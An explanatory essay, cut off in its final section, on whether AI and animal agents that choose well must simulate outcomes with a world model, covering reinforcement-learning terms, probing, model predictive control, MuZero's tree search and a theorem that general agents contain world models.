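# World models and simulated choices: does planning require simulation?

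## What it means to hold a world model and to simulate with it

A world model is information inside an agent, such as a person, animal, robot or program, that tracks what the world is like and how it changes. The idea is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and so act more safely (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*).

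Craik combined two ideas, that an organism has a model of the world and that it runs the model on possible actions before taking one. The first can be true without the second, just as a person can own a map and never trace a route on it. Researchers disagree about whether choosing well requires an agent to try out possible actions in a model and compare the predicted outcomes, or whether the same knowledge can guide action in some other form.

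### The vocabulary, in a small maze

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward. A small maze can introduce them. An agent stands at a junction, S. If it goes left, it enters corridor L, which leads to room A with probability 0.8 and room B with probability 0.2. If it goes right, it enters corridor R, which always leads to room C. Room A holds 10 units of food, B holds none and C holds 6.

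The *state* is how things stand at a given moment. In the maze, it is the agent's location. Outside toy problems, the state is rarely this easy to know. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds 3D world generators, describes the state as complete in principle but never directly visible to the agent, which receives only observations such as pixels or sensor readings. An *action* is something the agent can do, here turning left or right. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, here the units of food.

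A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation, and sometimes a goal, to an action. "Always turn left at S" is a policy. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lets it depend on the task and on everything the agent has observed and done so far. Neither definition includes prediction, so a policy can be just a list of situations and the action to take in each.

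*Value* is the total reward that an agent expects from a state or an action onwards. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the standard formula for the value of a state *s* under a policy π:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k}\;\middle|\;S_t=s\right]$$

The expectation averages over everything that might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the maze is short, γ can be 1, and value then equals expected food.

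A *forward model* is a function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state or its probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a). Other names for it are "transition model" and "dynamics model". For corridor L its entry reads: A with 0.8, B with 0.2. Together with the rewards, it lets the agent work out what each action is worth:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Left comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and right comes to 6. The agent should go left.

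A *rollout* is a sequence of predicted states made by repeatedly applying the forward model to its own output. For example, S and "left" give L, and L gives A. In a *sandbox simulation*, the agent stays where it is, rolls out left and right, and picks the action with the better predicted outcome. Some forward models return the probabilities of all possible next states. Others randomly sample one next state, so the agent has to average over many rollouts. A single rollout for left would end in B a fifth of the time, and the agent would then wrongly conclude that right is better.

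### A change of reward

Suppose the food in A drops from 10 units to 5. An experimenter carries the agent to A, lets it eat there until it learns the new amount, and puts it back at S. Left is now worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, and right is still worth 6.

An agent that runs rollouts predicts that going left leads through L to A or B, looks up the new reward for A, which is 4, and switches to turning right on its next trip.

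Now take an agent that stores values and has no forward model. The usual name for it is *model-free*, which means that its designers trained it to act without building a forward model in (it may still learn one by itself, which matters for neural networks). It holds the number 8 for left and 6 for right, and it adjusts such numbers only from what it meets one step later. The rule that Russek and colleagues describe computes a prediction error,

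$$\delta=R(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

and moves the stored V(s) a fraction α of the way towards what actually came next. The visit to A has corrected the value of A, and nothing else. So the agent goes left. If it comes out in A, it marks corridor L down, since L has led to a room that it now rates at 5. Only on the following trip can the lower value of L start to pull down the number for left. With α at 0.1, a common sort of setting, the average stored value of left takes 17 trips to sink below 6. All that time the agent walks away from the better option, though it knows perfectly well what is in room A.

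Russek and colleagues stress that the two agents differ in kind, not in learning speed. Once the model-based agent has learned about the change locally, it needs no retraining. The model-free agent generally has to travel from the test position to the changed spot before its choice at the test position improves. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the model-free agent's advantage: it needs little computation because it reads a number from a look-up table, while the model-based agent has to search.

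Psychologists use the same logic on living subjects. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* explains how they make an outcome less valuable, for instance by feeding an animal until it no longer wants the food, and then watch whether its behaviour changes quickly or only after new experience of the reward. The example's odds also resemble those in the maze of *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, where a left turn at the first choice led to one second choice 80% of the time and to another 20% of the time.

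An immediate switch is good evidence against stored values of this simple kind. It doesn't prove that the agent ran a rollout, because an agent with a stored table of how often each room follows each choice (a *successor representation*) could multiply that table by the new rewards and also get 4.

Some cases are mixed. An agent might look just one step ahead, to L and R, and then use the stored values of the two corridors. It uses a forward model when it chooses, but it still goes left because the stored value of L is out of date. New information about A can affect its choice only if its rollout reaches A.

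The agent could also simulate between trips, using its forward model to imagine many walks through L and correct its stored values. Russek and colleagues trace this idea to Dyna, an architecture by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. After enough imagined walks, the agent's stored value for left is near 4, and on its next real visit to S it turns right without simulating anything. This is *background planning*, in which simulated experience trains the policy or its values beforehand. In *decision-time planning*, the agent uses predicted consequences at the moment of choice. *Amortisation* means storing the results of earlier search or simulation in a policy, so that later choices need only one quick computation. An observer who saw only the turn at S could not tell whether the agent had simulated a second earlier, the night before, or never.

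Much of the technical literature uses "planning" for all of this. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) defines it as taking a model as input and producing or improving a policy. That definition makes a model necessary for planning but leaves open the question of when the agent runs it.

### Four things that go by one name

When someone claims that an agent has a world model, they may mean any of four things:

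1. The agent represents the present state. Something inside it differs according to whether it is at S or in corridor L.
2. It encodes how actions change states. Something inside it amounts to the entry "from L: A with 0.8, B with 0.2".
3. It produces rollouts, by feeding its predictions back into its own forward model.
4. It compares the rollouts of rival actions and chooses by the result.

Each can be present without the next. A tracking collar represents the agent's location but not what a left turn would do. Similarly, a neural network that chooses moves in a board game might encode where every piece stands and map that position directly to a move, without representing how the move would change the board.

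Knowing what follows from an action doesn't guarantee usable rollouts. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works that has not yet been peer reviewed, distinguishes a "predictor", which is accurate one step ahead, from a "simulator", whose predictions stay coherent when chained. The difference is mostly due to accumulating error. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that in normal operation each real observation corrects the agent's internal state, whereas in a rollout the learned transition runs without those corrections, so its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. If one wrong step makes the whole rollout wrong, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get a twenty-step rollout right about 36% of the time. An agent may also leave its forward model unused, or use it for something other than rollouts, such as flagging surprises when a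 prediction fails.

Models often run rollouts without comparing actions. Chu and colleagues give the example of a weather emulator, which can simulate days of weather but has no planner. Background planning is another case. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes systems that simulate candidate action sequences and pick a promising one from systems that train a reactive policy inside imagined rollouts. The reactive policy learns from simulation but does not simulate when it acts.

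A system's rollouts can be fluent but useless for choosing between actions if it predicts the same future for each one. Chu and colleagues propose testing for this directly by starting twice from the same state, changing one action in the sequence, and measuring whether the two predicted futures diverge in a way that matters to the task. They add that current benchmarks check this much less often than output quality.

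The items on this list don't always depend on the ones before them. World Labs describes video generators that make convincing footage of a city without explicitly representing its three-dimensional structure, so the buildings fall apart when a viewer tries to drive between them. Such a system produces a kind of rollout from a poor representation of the state. Evidence for one item on the list is not yet evidence for the next, and claims about "world models" in AI often conflate them.

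### The model and the planner

A forward model alone can't compare actions. Chu and colleagues call the world model *descriptive*, because it approximates how states evolve under actions, and the planner *normative*, because it chooses actions to serve an objective. The planner queries the model for the result of an action, such as going left, and the model returns a prediction. *Physical AI* makes the same distinction, in which the model supplies the imagined futures and the agent or planner scores the candidate actions.

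A model alone does not determine a choice. In the maze with the original rewards, two planners can get the same predictions from the same model and still choose differently. A planner that averages over outcomes scores left at 8 and right at 6, so it goes left. A cautious planner that scores each action by its worst outcome scores left at 0 and right at 6, so it goes right.

Chu and colleagues give two practical reasons for keeping the roles separate. The first is that one model can serve many planners. The second is that when an agent fails, its makers need to know which part failed, because the remedy differs. If an agent turns right in the original maze, its model may wrongly predict that L leads to A only half the time, which puts the value of left at 5. Or its model may be perfect, but its search never tried left.

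Some builders enforce the split between world model and planner in code. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) studies language-model agents that write programs to solve ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent's instructions require a world model and, in a separate file, a planner that takes the model's internal state and returns a list of actions that completes the level, or nothing if it finds none. They also forbid pathfinding outside the explicit world model. Anyone can read such a system's files to see whether it simulates before it acts.

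Few systems are this easy to interpret, and the word "planner" has no fixed meaning. World Labs uses it for anything that takes an observation and a goal and outputs an action. Chu and colleagues count a policy, a value function or a search procedure as filling the planner's role. The rule "turn left at S" qualifies under either definition, even though it involves no prediction.

### What current authors mean by the term

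Several research communities use the term "world model", and each means something different by it. World Labs sorts the systems now called world models into renderers, which output observations for people to view; simulators, which output states that a program can compute on; and planners, which output actions. It traces the term's original meaning to the loop in which an agent acts, the state changes and new observations arrive, and it regards the three kinds of system as different projections of that loop.

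Zhu deliberately defines a world model broadly. Whatever a system has learned to encode about how its environment is arranged, what condition it is in or how it changes will count, as long as this helps the system to understand, predict or decide. An encoding of the present state therefore qualifies. Zhu notes that even an action policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a world model. Chu and colleagues also require that the model can be used to work out what would follow from an intervention.

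The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus on what a world model is and describes two camps. One treats it as an instrument for understanding, which compresses sensory input into a stable picture of the present situation. The other treats it as an instrument for prediction and judges it by how well it predicts future states. The team's own description also shifts. The abstract introduces world models as "internal simulators", but a few pages later the team argues that their defining task is compression and that the ability to simulate follows from compressing well. The team also cites with approval the stricter view of Xing and colleagues that the purpose of a world model is to simulate the possibilities an agent can act on.

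These disagreements are partly about terminology, and a reader can use the four-item list to translate between them. They cause problems when an author establishes one item but draws conclusions that require another. For example, finding that a network encodes the positions of pieces on a board shows that it represents the state of the board, but it takes separate evidence to show that the network considers future positions before it moves.

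### Looking inside a trained network

That evidence is hard to get because a trained network has no component labeled as a planner. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. Most of the evidence about what networks represent and whether they look ahead comes from two methods.

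A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activity at one layer, labels each recording with the fact of interest (say, whether the agent is in corridor L or R), trains the classifier on some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method with simple linear classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). High accuracy shows that the activity contains the information in a form the classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established, yet *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records that researchers have sometimes read good probe performance as an explanation of how the network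 does its job. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) adds that a powerful probe may learn to compute the fact instead of finding it already encoded. A probe can also miss information that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, so a linear probe that finds nothing may have missed information encoded non-linearly. Probes for *future* states are hard to interpret for another reason. In the maze, a classifier trained to detect "this agent will reach A" can be right 80% of the time about agents in corridor L merely by detecting that they are in corridor L, so its accuracy wouldn't show that it had read a prediction from the agent's activity.

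A *causal intervention* changes the internal activity and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers often use probes to decide where to intervene. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the directions probes identify have been used to steer a network's activity as well as to measure it. If a researcher finds the activity that encodes the reward in room A, changes the value from 10 to 5 and nothing else, and the agent then turns right, that activity affects the choice, which a probe alone could not establish. The result doesn't show how, because the edit may have altered the end of a rollout or triggered a learned association directly from "A is poor" to "turn right". To test more directly for a rollout, the researcher would have to edit a predicted state in the middle of the sequence, for instance by making the imagined left turn lead into corridor R, and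 check whether the predicted room and then the choice change accordingly. A null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network may also encode the same fact somewhere the edit missed.

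## The view that choosing well requires simulation

Craik thought that organisms run a small-scale model of the world. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he described how a thinker translates an outside process into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into the world. An engineer does this when designing a bridge, and can learn from the calculations that a beam is too thin before building it. The model doesn't have to look like what it models. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that moves as the tides do in the respects that matter.

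The philosopher Daniel Dennett put the same idea in evolutionary terms in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A "Darwinian creature" inherits its behaviour, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour works poorly. A "Skinnerian creature", named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, tries things out and repeats what works, so it learns only if its early mistakes don't kill it. A "Popperian creature", named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests its options internally and discards the worst before acting, which Popper said lets our hypotheses die in our stead.

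The Popperian creature's advantage is greatest where mistakes are irreversible. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, use medical decisions as their test case for this reason. A doctor can't learn by trial and error which treatments are fatal. They judge a world model by whether it supports reasoning about interventions, regardless of how realistic its rollouts look.

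Dennett's support for simulation is weaker than it first appears, though. He did not think that the inner environment where a creature tests its options had to be a replica of the outer world, and in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) he allowed that a bodily reaction such as nausea or fear could veto some options. A creature that feels sick at the thought of jumping has rejected a bad option without predicting a sequence of states.

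### A world model as a sandbox

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) go further in *Critiques of World Models*, arguing that the main purpose of a world model is to simulate the possibilities an agent can act on, and that it should serve as "a sandbox for reasoning and thought-experiment". Their example is a self-interested person who sees someone crying. He could reason straight from his goal and offer help at once to stop the crying, or he could imagine several outcomes (he wears himself out, she stops crying, she keeps crying but is grateful) and decide by the expected reward.

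This standard excludes many systems that people call world models. Xing and colleagues classify video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as video tools, because they produce fixed sequences that don't respond to alternative actions. They count AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions, as a special case of reasoning by simulation, in which the rules of Go served as the world model. *PAN* (2025), which describes a system built on Xing and colleagues' proposed architecture, also says that visual realism alone does not make a system a world model.

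Their decision rule starts from the agent's *belief state* ŝ, an internal estimate of how things stand, since a real agent has only its sensors to go on. For each candidate sequence of actions, the agent considers every sequence of states that might follow. It adds up the rewards along the way and the value of the state where the rollout stops, weights that total by the probability that its world model gives to the sequence of states, and sums the results. It then chooses the sequence of actions with the highest sum:

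$$\pi^*_f(\hat s_t)=\arg\max_{a_{t:T-1}}\sum_{\hat s_{t+1:T}}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma_k\, r(g,\hat s_k)+\gamma_T V^g_{\pi,f}(\hat s_T)\right)\prod_{i=t}^{T-1}p_f(\hat s_{i+1}\mid \hat s_i,a_i)$$

Here *g* is the goal, *r* the reward under that goal, *T* the step at which the rollout stops, and *p_f* the forward model. In the maze, the rule gives the same scores as before, 8 for "left" and 6 for "right".

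The rewards and the final value *V* depend on the goal, but the forward model *p_f* does not. An agent that gets a new goal can therefore keep its forward model and only has to rescore the futures. The exception is *V*. Unless the rollout runs to the end of the task, the agent needs an estimate of the value of what comes after the rollout, and it has normally learned and stored that estimate, so even this rule combines simulation with stored answers.

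The rule also does not show that simulation is necessary. Xing and colleagues derive it from a definition of the optimal agent that depends only on what the agent chooses, so a huge look-up table that returned the same actions would score just as well.

Xing and colleagues favour training the agent by reinforcement learning on experience generated by the world model. The agent they sketch would also compute many possible states, actions and outcomes in advance, cache them, and select from the cache according to its current beliefs when it has to choose. Most of its simulating would happen before the decision, instead of everything being simulated afresh at each step, so their view is compatible with quite fast choices.

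A later version of the paper, titled *Critique of World Model*, has a milder tone. Its abstract surveys approaches and their trade-offs and no longer mentions critiques of several schools of thought. The central claim about simulating all actionable possibilities is unchanged.

### The argument from novelty

What would make simulation necessary is an argument about new situations, which runs roughly as follows:

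1. An agent with a varied life meets more combinations of situation and goal than it could store answers for.
2. A forward model can handle these combinations, because the agent can chain its one-step predictions in new orders and score the results against any goal.
3. So an agent that meets enough novelty has to run a forward model in order to choose well.

A forward model can require far less storage than a table of answers. A building might have 100 rooms with four exits each, and any of 20 doors may be locked on a given day. A table with an answer for every start, destination and pattern of locks needs 100 × 99 × 2²⁰ entries, or about 10.4 billion. A forward model needs 400 entries, one for where each exit leads, plus a record of which doors are locked that day. With this information, the agent can find its way even when it has never encountered that pattern of locks.

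Xing and colleagues add that the same mechanisms recur in different settings, so a scuba diver's sense of how the body moves underwater would probably help on the Moon. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), which adopts their definition, makes the same point.

The count is right, but it compares simulation with a table. A trained policy is not a table, because a neural network can respond sensibly to many situations that were not in its training data. The argument must therefore also assume that no quick computation could produce good answers to the new combinations. This is plausible for the locked building, because one locked door can change the whole route. It is less plausible for steering round a bend slightly tighter than any in training, where turning the wheel slightly further is enough.

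Chu and colleagues hold a more moderate version of the view. In their account, an agent reacts with fast one-step predictions most of the time, but simulates several steps when the task requires it to compare sequences of actions, reason about what would have happened otherwise, or check that a plan respects the constraints of its domain. In this version, simulation is necessary for some choices, and the dispute is over how many.

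### Sampling and refining sequences of actions

*Model predictive control* is a standard way to run such a simulation, with a long history in chemical plants and oil refineries. One common form works like this:

1. The agent estimates the present state from its observations.
2. It draws a few hundred sequences of actions at random, each perhaps ten steps long.
3. It rolls each sequence out in the forward model and scores the predicted states against the goal.
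4. It keeps the best tenth or so, draws a new batch that resembles them, and scores those, repeating this a few times.
5. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes what actually happens, and starts again.

The procedure needs only predictions from the forward model, so it works with almost any kind of model, but it takes a lot of computation. If the agent tries 500 ten-step sequences in the first batch and 500 more in each of four rounds of refinement, it makes 25,000 predictions to choose one action. It then discards the other nine actions in the winning sequence.

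In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a whole agent built around this loop. The agent has a perception module that estimates the state, a world model that predicts later states, a cost module that scores them and an actor that proposes actions. A configurator module adjusts the others to the task. In the fast mode, "Mode-1", the actor's policy turns the perceived state directly into an action. In the slow mode, "Mode-2", the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, the cost module adds up their cost, and the actor revises the sequence to reduce it.

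LeCun's agent can also revise a planned sequence of actions without random sampling. Its modules are neural networks, so if the actions are continuous quantities such as motor forces, the agent can calculate how a small change in each one would affect the total cost, then adjust them all together to lower that cost. LeCun also wants the agent to train its fast policy on the results of the slow mode, so that it needs less simulation for similar tasks later. The agent therefore needs simulation most when a task is new, which is consistent with the argument from novelty.

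Xing and colleagues dispute much of this proposal. LeCun's predictor outputs an encoding of the next observation and not the observation itself, so that it can ignore unpredictable detail. Xing and colleagues write the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(h(o),a)-h(o')\rVert\right]$$

where *h* encodes an observation, *f* predicts the next encoding, and *o′* is what the agent observed next. They prove that a useless solution minimises this loss. If *h* turns every observation into the same constant and *f* always predicts that constant, the loss is zero and the system has learned nothing about the world. Designers can prevent the collapse with extra terms in the loss, which Xing and colleagues consider hard to tune and hard to understand. They would instead train the model to reconstruct the next observation, which ties its internal states to something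 it can check. This part of the quarrel concerns how to train a simulator, and both sides assume that the agent should have one.

### Searching a tree of moves

A chess player can't make a move slightly more to the left, so small adjustments are no use there. Programs for such games search a tree in which the root is the present position and each branch is a move. *Monte Carlo tree search* grows this tree unevenly and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Each simulation has four stages:

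- *Selection*: starting from the root, the program repeatedly picks a branch that has done well so far or that it has barely tried.
- *Expansion*: when it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
- *Evaluation*: it estimates how good the new position is. Older versions did this by playing random moves to the end of the game.
- *Backup*: it passes the estimate back up the path, updating the average value and visit count of every move along it.

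After hundreds of simulations the program plays the move it has visited most, or samples a move in proportion to the visits.

The selection rule determines where the effort goes. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the version that DeepMind's programs use. At a state *z* the search picks the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a)+c\cdot\pi_\theta(a\mid z)\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

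*Q* is the average value found so far, *N* is the number of visits, and π_θ is the *policy prior*, a trained network's initial estimate of how likely each move is to be right. The constant *c* starts at about 1.25.

Suppose the search has tried move X eight times, with an average value of 0.5, and move Y once, with a value of 0.4. The priors are 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y. X scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/9 ≈ 0.79, and Y scores 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/2 ≈ 0.96. The search tries Y next, even though X has the higher average, because one visit is little evidence of Y's value. If that simulation lowers Y's average to 0.1, Y's score falls to about 0.50 while X's is about 0.81, and the search goes back to X.

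"Rollout" can mean random play to the end of a game or, more broadly, a chain of predicted states. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) uses the narrower sense when it describes the search in MuZero, a later DeepMind program, as Monte Carlo tree search "without the rollouts". MuZero replaces the random play with a trained estimate of value, but each descent through its tree is still a rollout in the broader sense.

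### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero searched with the real rules of chess, shogi and Go, which its programmers supplied. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which searches with a model it learns from experience. The model consists of three learned functions. MuZero played the three board games at AlphaZero's level.

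The *representation function* turns past observations, such as board positions or frames from a screen, into a hidden state:

$$s^0=h_\theta(o_1,\ldots,o_t)$$

The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. This is the forward model:

$$r^k,s^k=g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k)$$

The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns the policy prior and a value:

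$$p^k,v^k=f_\theta(s^k)$$

To choose a move, MuZero first uses its representation function to encode its observations as a hidden state, the root of a search tree. The rest of the search uses only hidden states. Each simulation descends the tree, calls the dynamics function to add one new state, and calls the prediction function to evaluate it. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sketches how the same design could be used to control a network of drones, with a representation function that would take in positions, packet loss and battery levels.

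In training, MuZero starts from a position in a recorded game and feeds the next five moves into the dynamics function, one at a time. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the reward received, the policy with the distribution of visits that the search produced at that point, and the value with the final result (or, in Atari, with the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of later rewards). Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce the errors.

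No part of this loss compares a hidden state with an image or with the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues left that comparison out on purpose, because planning in pixels takes too much computation in large problems, and a model that has to reproduce every pixel uses most of its capacity on detail that may not matter. The search uses only rewards, values and policy priors. If two models return the same numbers for every sequence of actions, the search will choose the same move with either. The underlying idea, called *value equivalence*, is that the total reward along a path through the model should match the total along the same path in reality, and Kelvin's tide predictor met much the same standard.

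In the maze, a value-equivalent model could ignore the colour of the walls. It could even represent corridor L as a single state worth 8 and leave out rooms A and B. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) compares methods and similarly concludes that the model most useful for action is the one whose state suits the task, not the one that preserves the most information.

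Because its model is so spare, MuZero gives weaker support to the argument from novelty. Suppose the food in A drops from 10 units to 5. An agent whose model contains only "L, worth 8" can't work out that L is now worth 4, because nothing in the model corresponds to A. It needs more training, much like the model-free agent. The argument depends on a model that an agent can reuse for any goal, but MuZero's training shapes its model around one set of rewards. Many researchers had doubted that an agent could learn a model of visually complex games good enough to search in. MuZero's success shows that it can, but not that simulation lets an agent handle goals it has never had.

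### When errors compound

The most common objection to simulation is that errors accumulate over a rollout. A model that is 95% accurate per step gets only about 36% of twenty-step rollouts right. Greater accuracy only delays the problem, since a model that is 99% accurate per step still gets only about 37% of hundred-step rollouts right.

The usual reply is to look a short way ahead and replan often, as model predictive control does. With the same model, 95% accurate at each step, about 77% of five-step rollouts are free of error. Because the agent replans after each step, a mistake in one rollout doesn't carry over into the next. But the agent can't foresee anything beyond five steps, so it has to rely on a stored value for the rest. If that value is wrong, the agent may head into a dead end.

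A planner's rollouts also only need to be accurate enough to rank the better action first. In the maze, the true chance that L leads to A is 0.8, but an agent that believes any figure above 0.6 will still turn left. Xing and colleagues similarly argue that no model can exactly predict chaotic systems such as fluids over long periods, but a good model can still predict whether the water will spill. They add that LeCun's architecture has the same problem even though it predicts encodings, because it too feeds its predictions back into itself.

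Where a model's errors occur matters more than its average accuracy. A search looks for the best-scoring sequence of actions, so if the model wrongly predicts a very good outcome for some odd sequence, the search will tend to find it. In *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026), Hanzhe You and eight co-authors report that a model's fidelity on the states a planner can reach tracks how well the agent controls its environment.

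The evidence from MuZero is mixed. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let it search with its learned model for up to ten seconds a move, against about a tenth of a second in training, and it still matched a search that used the real rules. Jinke He and colleagues found larger errors in three simpler environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. They trained between 20 and 30 agents on each and compared the rewards the learned model predicted for sequences of actions with the actual rewards. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and it got worse the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero's policy prior reduces the effect of these errors by steering the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

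MuZero's model was weakest on unfamiliar sequences of actions, which are the ones an agent needs in a new situation. This casts doubt on the premise that an agent can recombine a forward model for any situation. The three environments are small, and a model trained on broader experience might do better, but the premise is an empirical claim about learned models and needs evidence.

### When trees explode

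The other standard objection is that there are too many possible sequences of choices for any agent to simulate them all. With 30 options at each step, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences over four steps and about 656 billion over eight. An empty Go board has 361 points, so the first two moves alone allow 129,960 sequences.

MuZero needs only 800 simulations because it searches a small fraction of the possible lines of play. Its policy prior proposes moves, and if it narrows 30 options to 3 at each step, looking four steps ahead produces 81 lines instead of 810,000. Its value function estimates how good a position is, which lets the search stop early. Stopping after two steps leaves 900 lines with all 30 options, or 9 with three.

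Abstraction helps in a different way, by letting each step of a plan cover more. Xing and colleagues propose layers of prediction, from raw sensation at the bottom to something like language at the top. A climber can then ignore the surface of the rock when choosing a route up a mountain, and the geography when choosing where to put a foot. A plan of four large steps may cover a whole day, which no search over muscle movements could do.

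These remedies work, but they replace some of the simulation with stored knowledge. The prior and the value function are trained networks that each produce an output in a single quick computation. If the prior gives a good move almost no chance, the search will visit it rarely or not at all, and may never reveal that it is good. Priors and values are also least reliable in situations unlike those in training, which is where simulation matters most according to the argument from novelty. An agent can compensate by searching more widely in unfamiliar situations, but then the number of lines starts to grow again.

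## The view that the knowledge is needed but the simulation is not

Policy priors and value functions keep a search small by storing what an agent has already worked out. An agent that stored enough might choose well without simulating anything at the moment of choice. It would still need to know how the world responds to its actions, but that knowledge could be stored in its policy instead of in a model it runs.

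Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of the first half of this claim: an agent that can reach many different goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design. They don't think the agent has to deliberate every time. They note that people also handle new tasks with quick heuristics and by drawing on similarities to old ones, but how well any agent generalises still depends on how well it can learn how the world works.

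Earlier theorems sounded similar but proved less. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator acts deterministically. A device that did the same thing in every state could meet that condition. Theorems in another tradition, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. Those beliefs may be false, so the theorems don't show that the agent has learned anything about its surroundings.

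### The theorem

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change, and the agent always sees the true state and can reach any state from any other. The agent receives a goal rather than a fixed reward, and its policy maps that goal and the history so far to an action.

The simplest goals specify a state or an action and whether it should occur now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together or join chains with "or". Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest chain.

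The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible policy, and for every goal ψ of depth n or less it must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent achieves }\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi)$$

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy reaches some goal half the time, the agent must reach it at least 45% of the time. The theorem is that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

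$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 when n is 51 and about 0.033 when n is 501. Longer goals therefore require more accurate knowledge, even from a poor agent. If δ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the bound at n = 501 is still 0.1.

Rare events are an exception. For a transition with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.021, twice the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

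### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the maze has a way back to S from every room, and an outsider wants to find out what the agent has learned about corridor L. She gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then reach room A at most k times in ten walks through L, or it can turn right first and then reach A more than k times in ten walks through L. The first turn commits the agent to one option, so a good agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve.

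L leads to A with probability 0.8. When k is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.32 and "more than 7" a probability of 0.68, so the agent turns right. When k is 8, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it turns left. The outsider raises k from 0, sees the agent switch at 8 out of 10, and concludes that the probability of L leading to A is about 0.8. She only needs to see the first turn each time, so the agent doesn't have to complete any of the walks.

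More attempts give a finer scale. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (get to L and walk on, then arrive in the right place) and the opening turn adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. The 0.105 in the earlier calculation corresponds to 25 attempts. The failure rate can make the switching point less exact. In the ten-walk example, an agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at exactly the right point, because turning right at k = 8 would cut its chance of success from 0.62 to 0.38. With hundreds of walks, the two chances are nearly equal around the switching point, so the agent may switch a little early or late.

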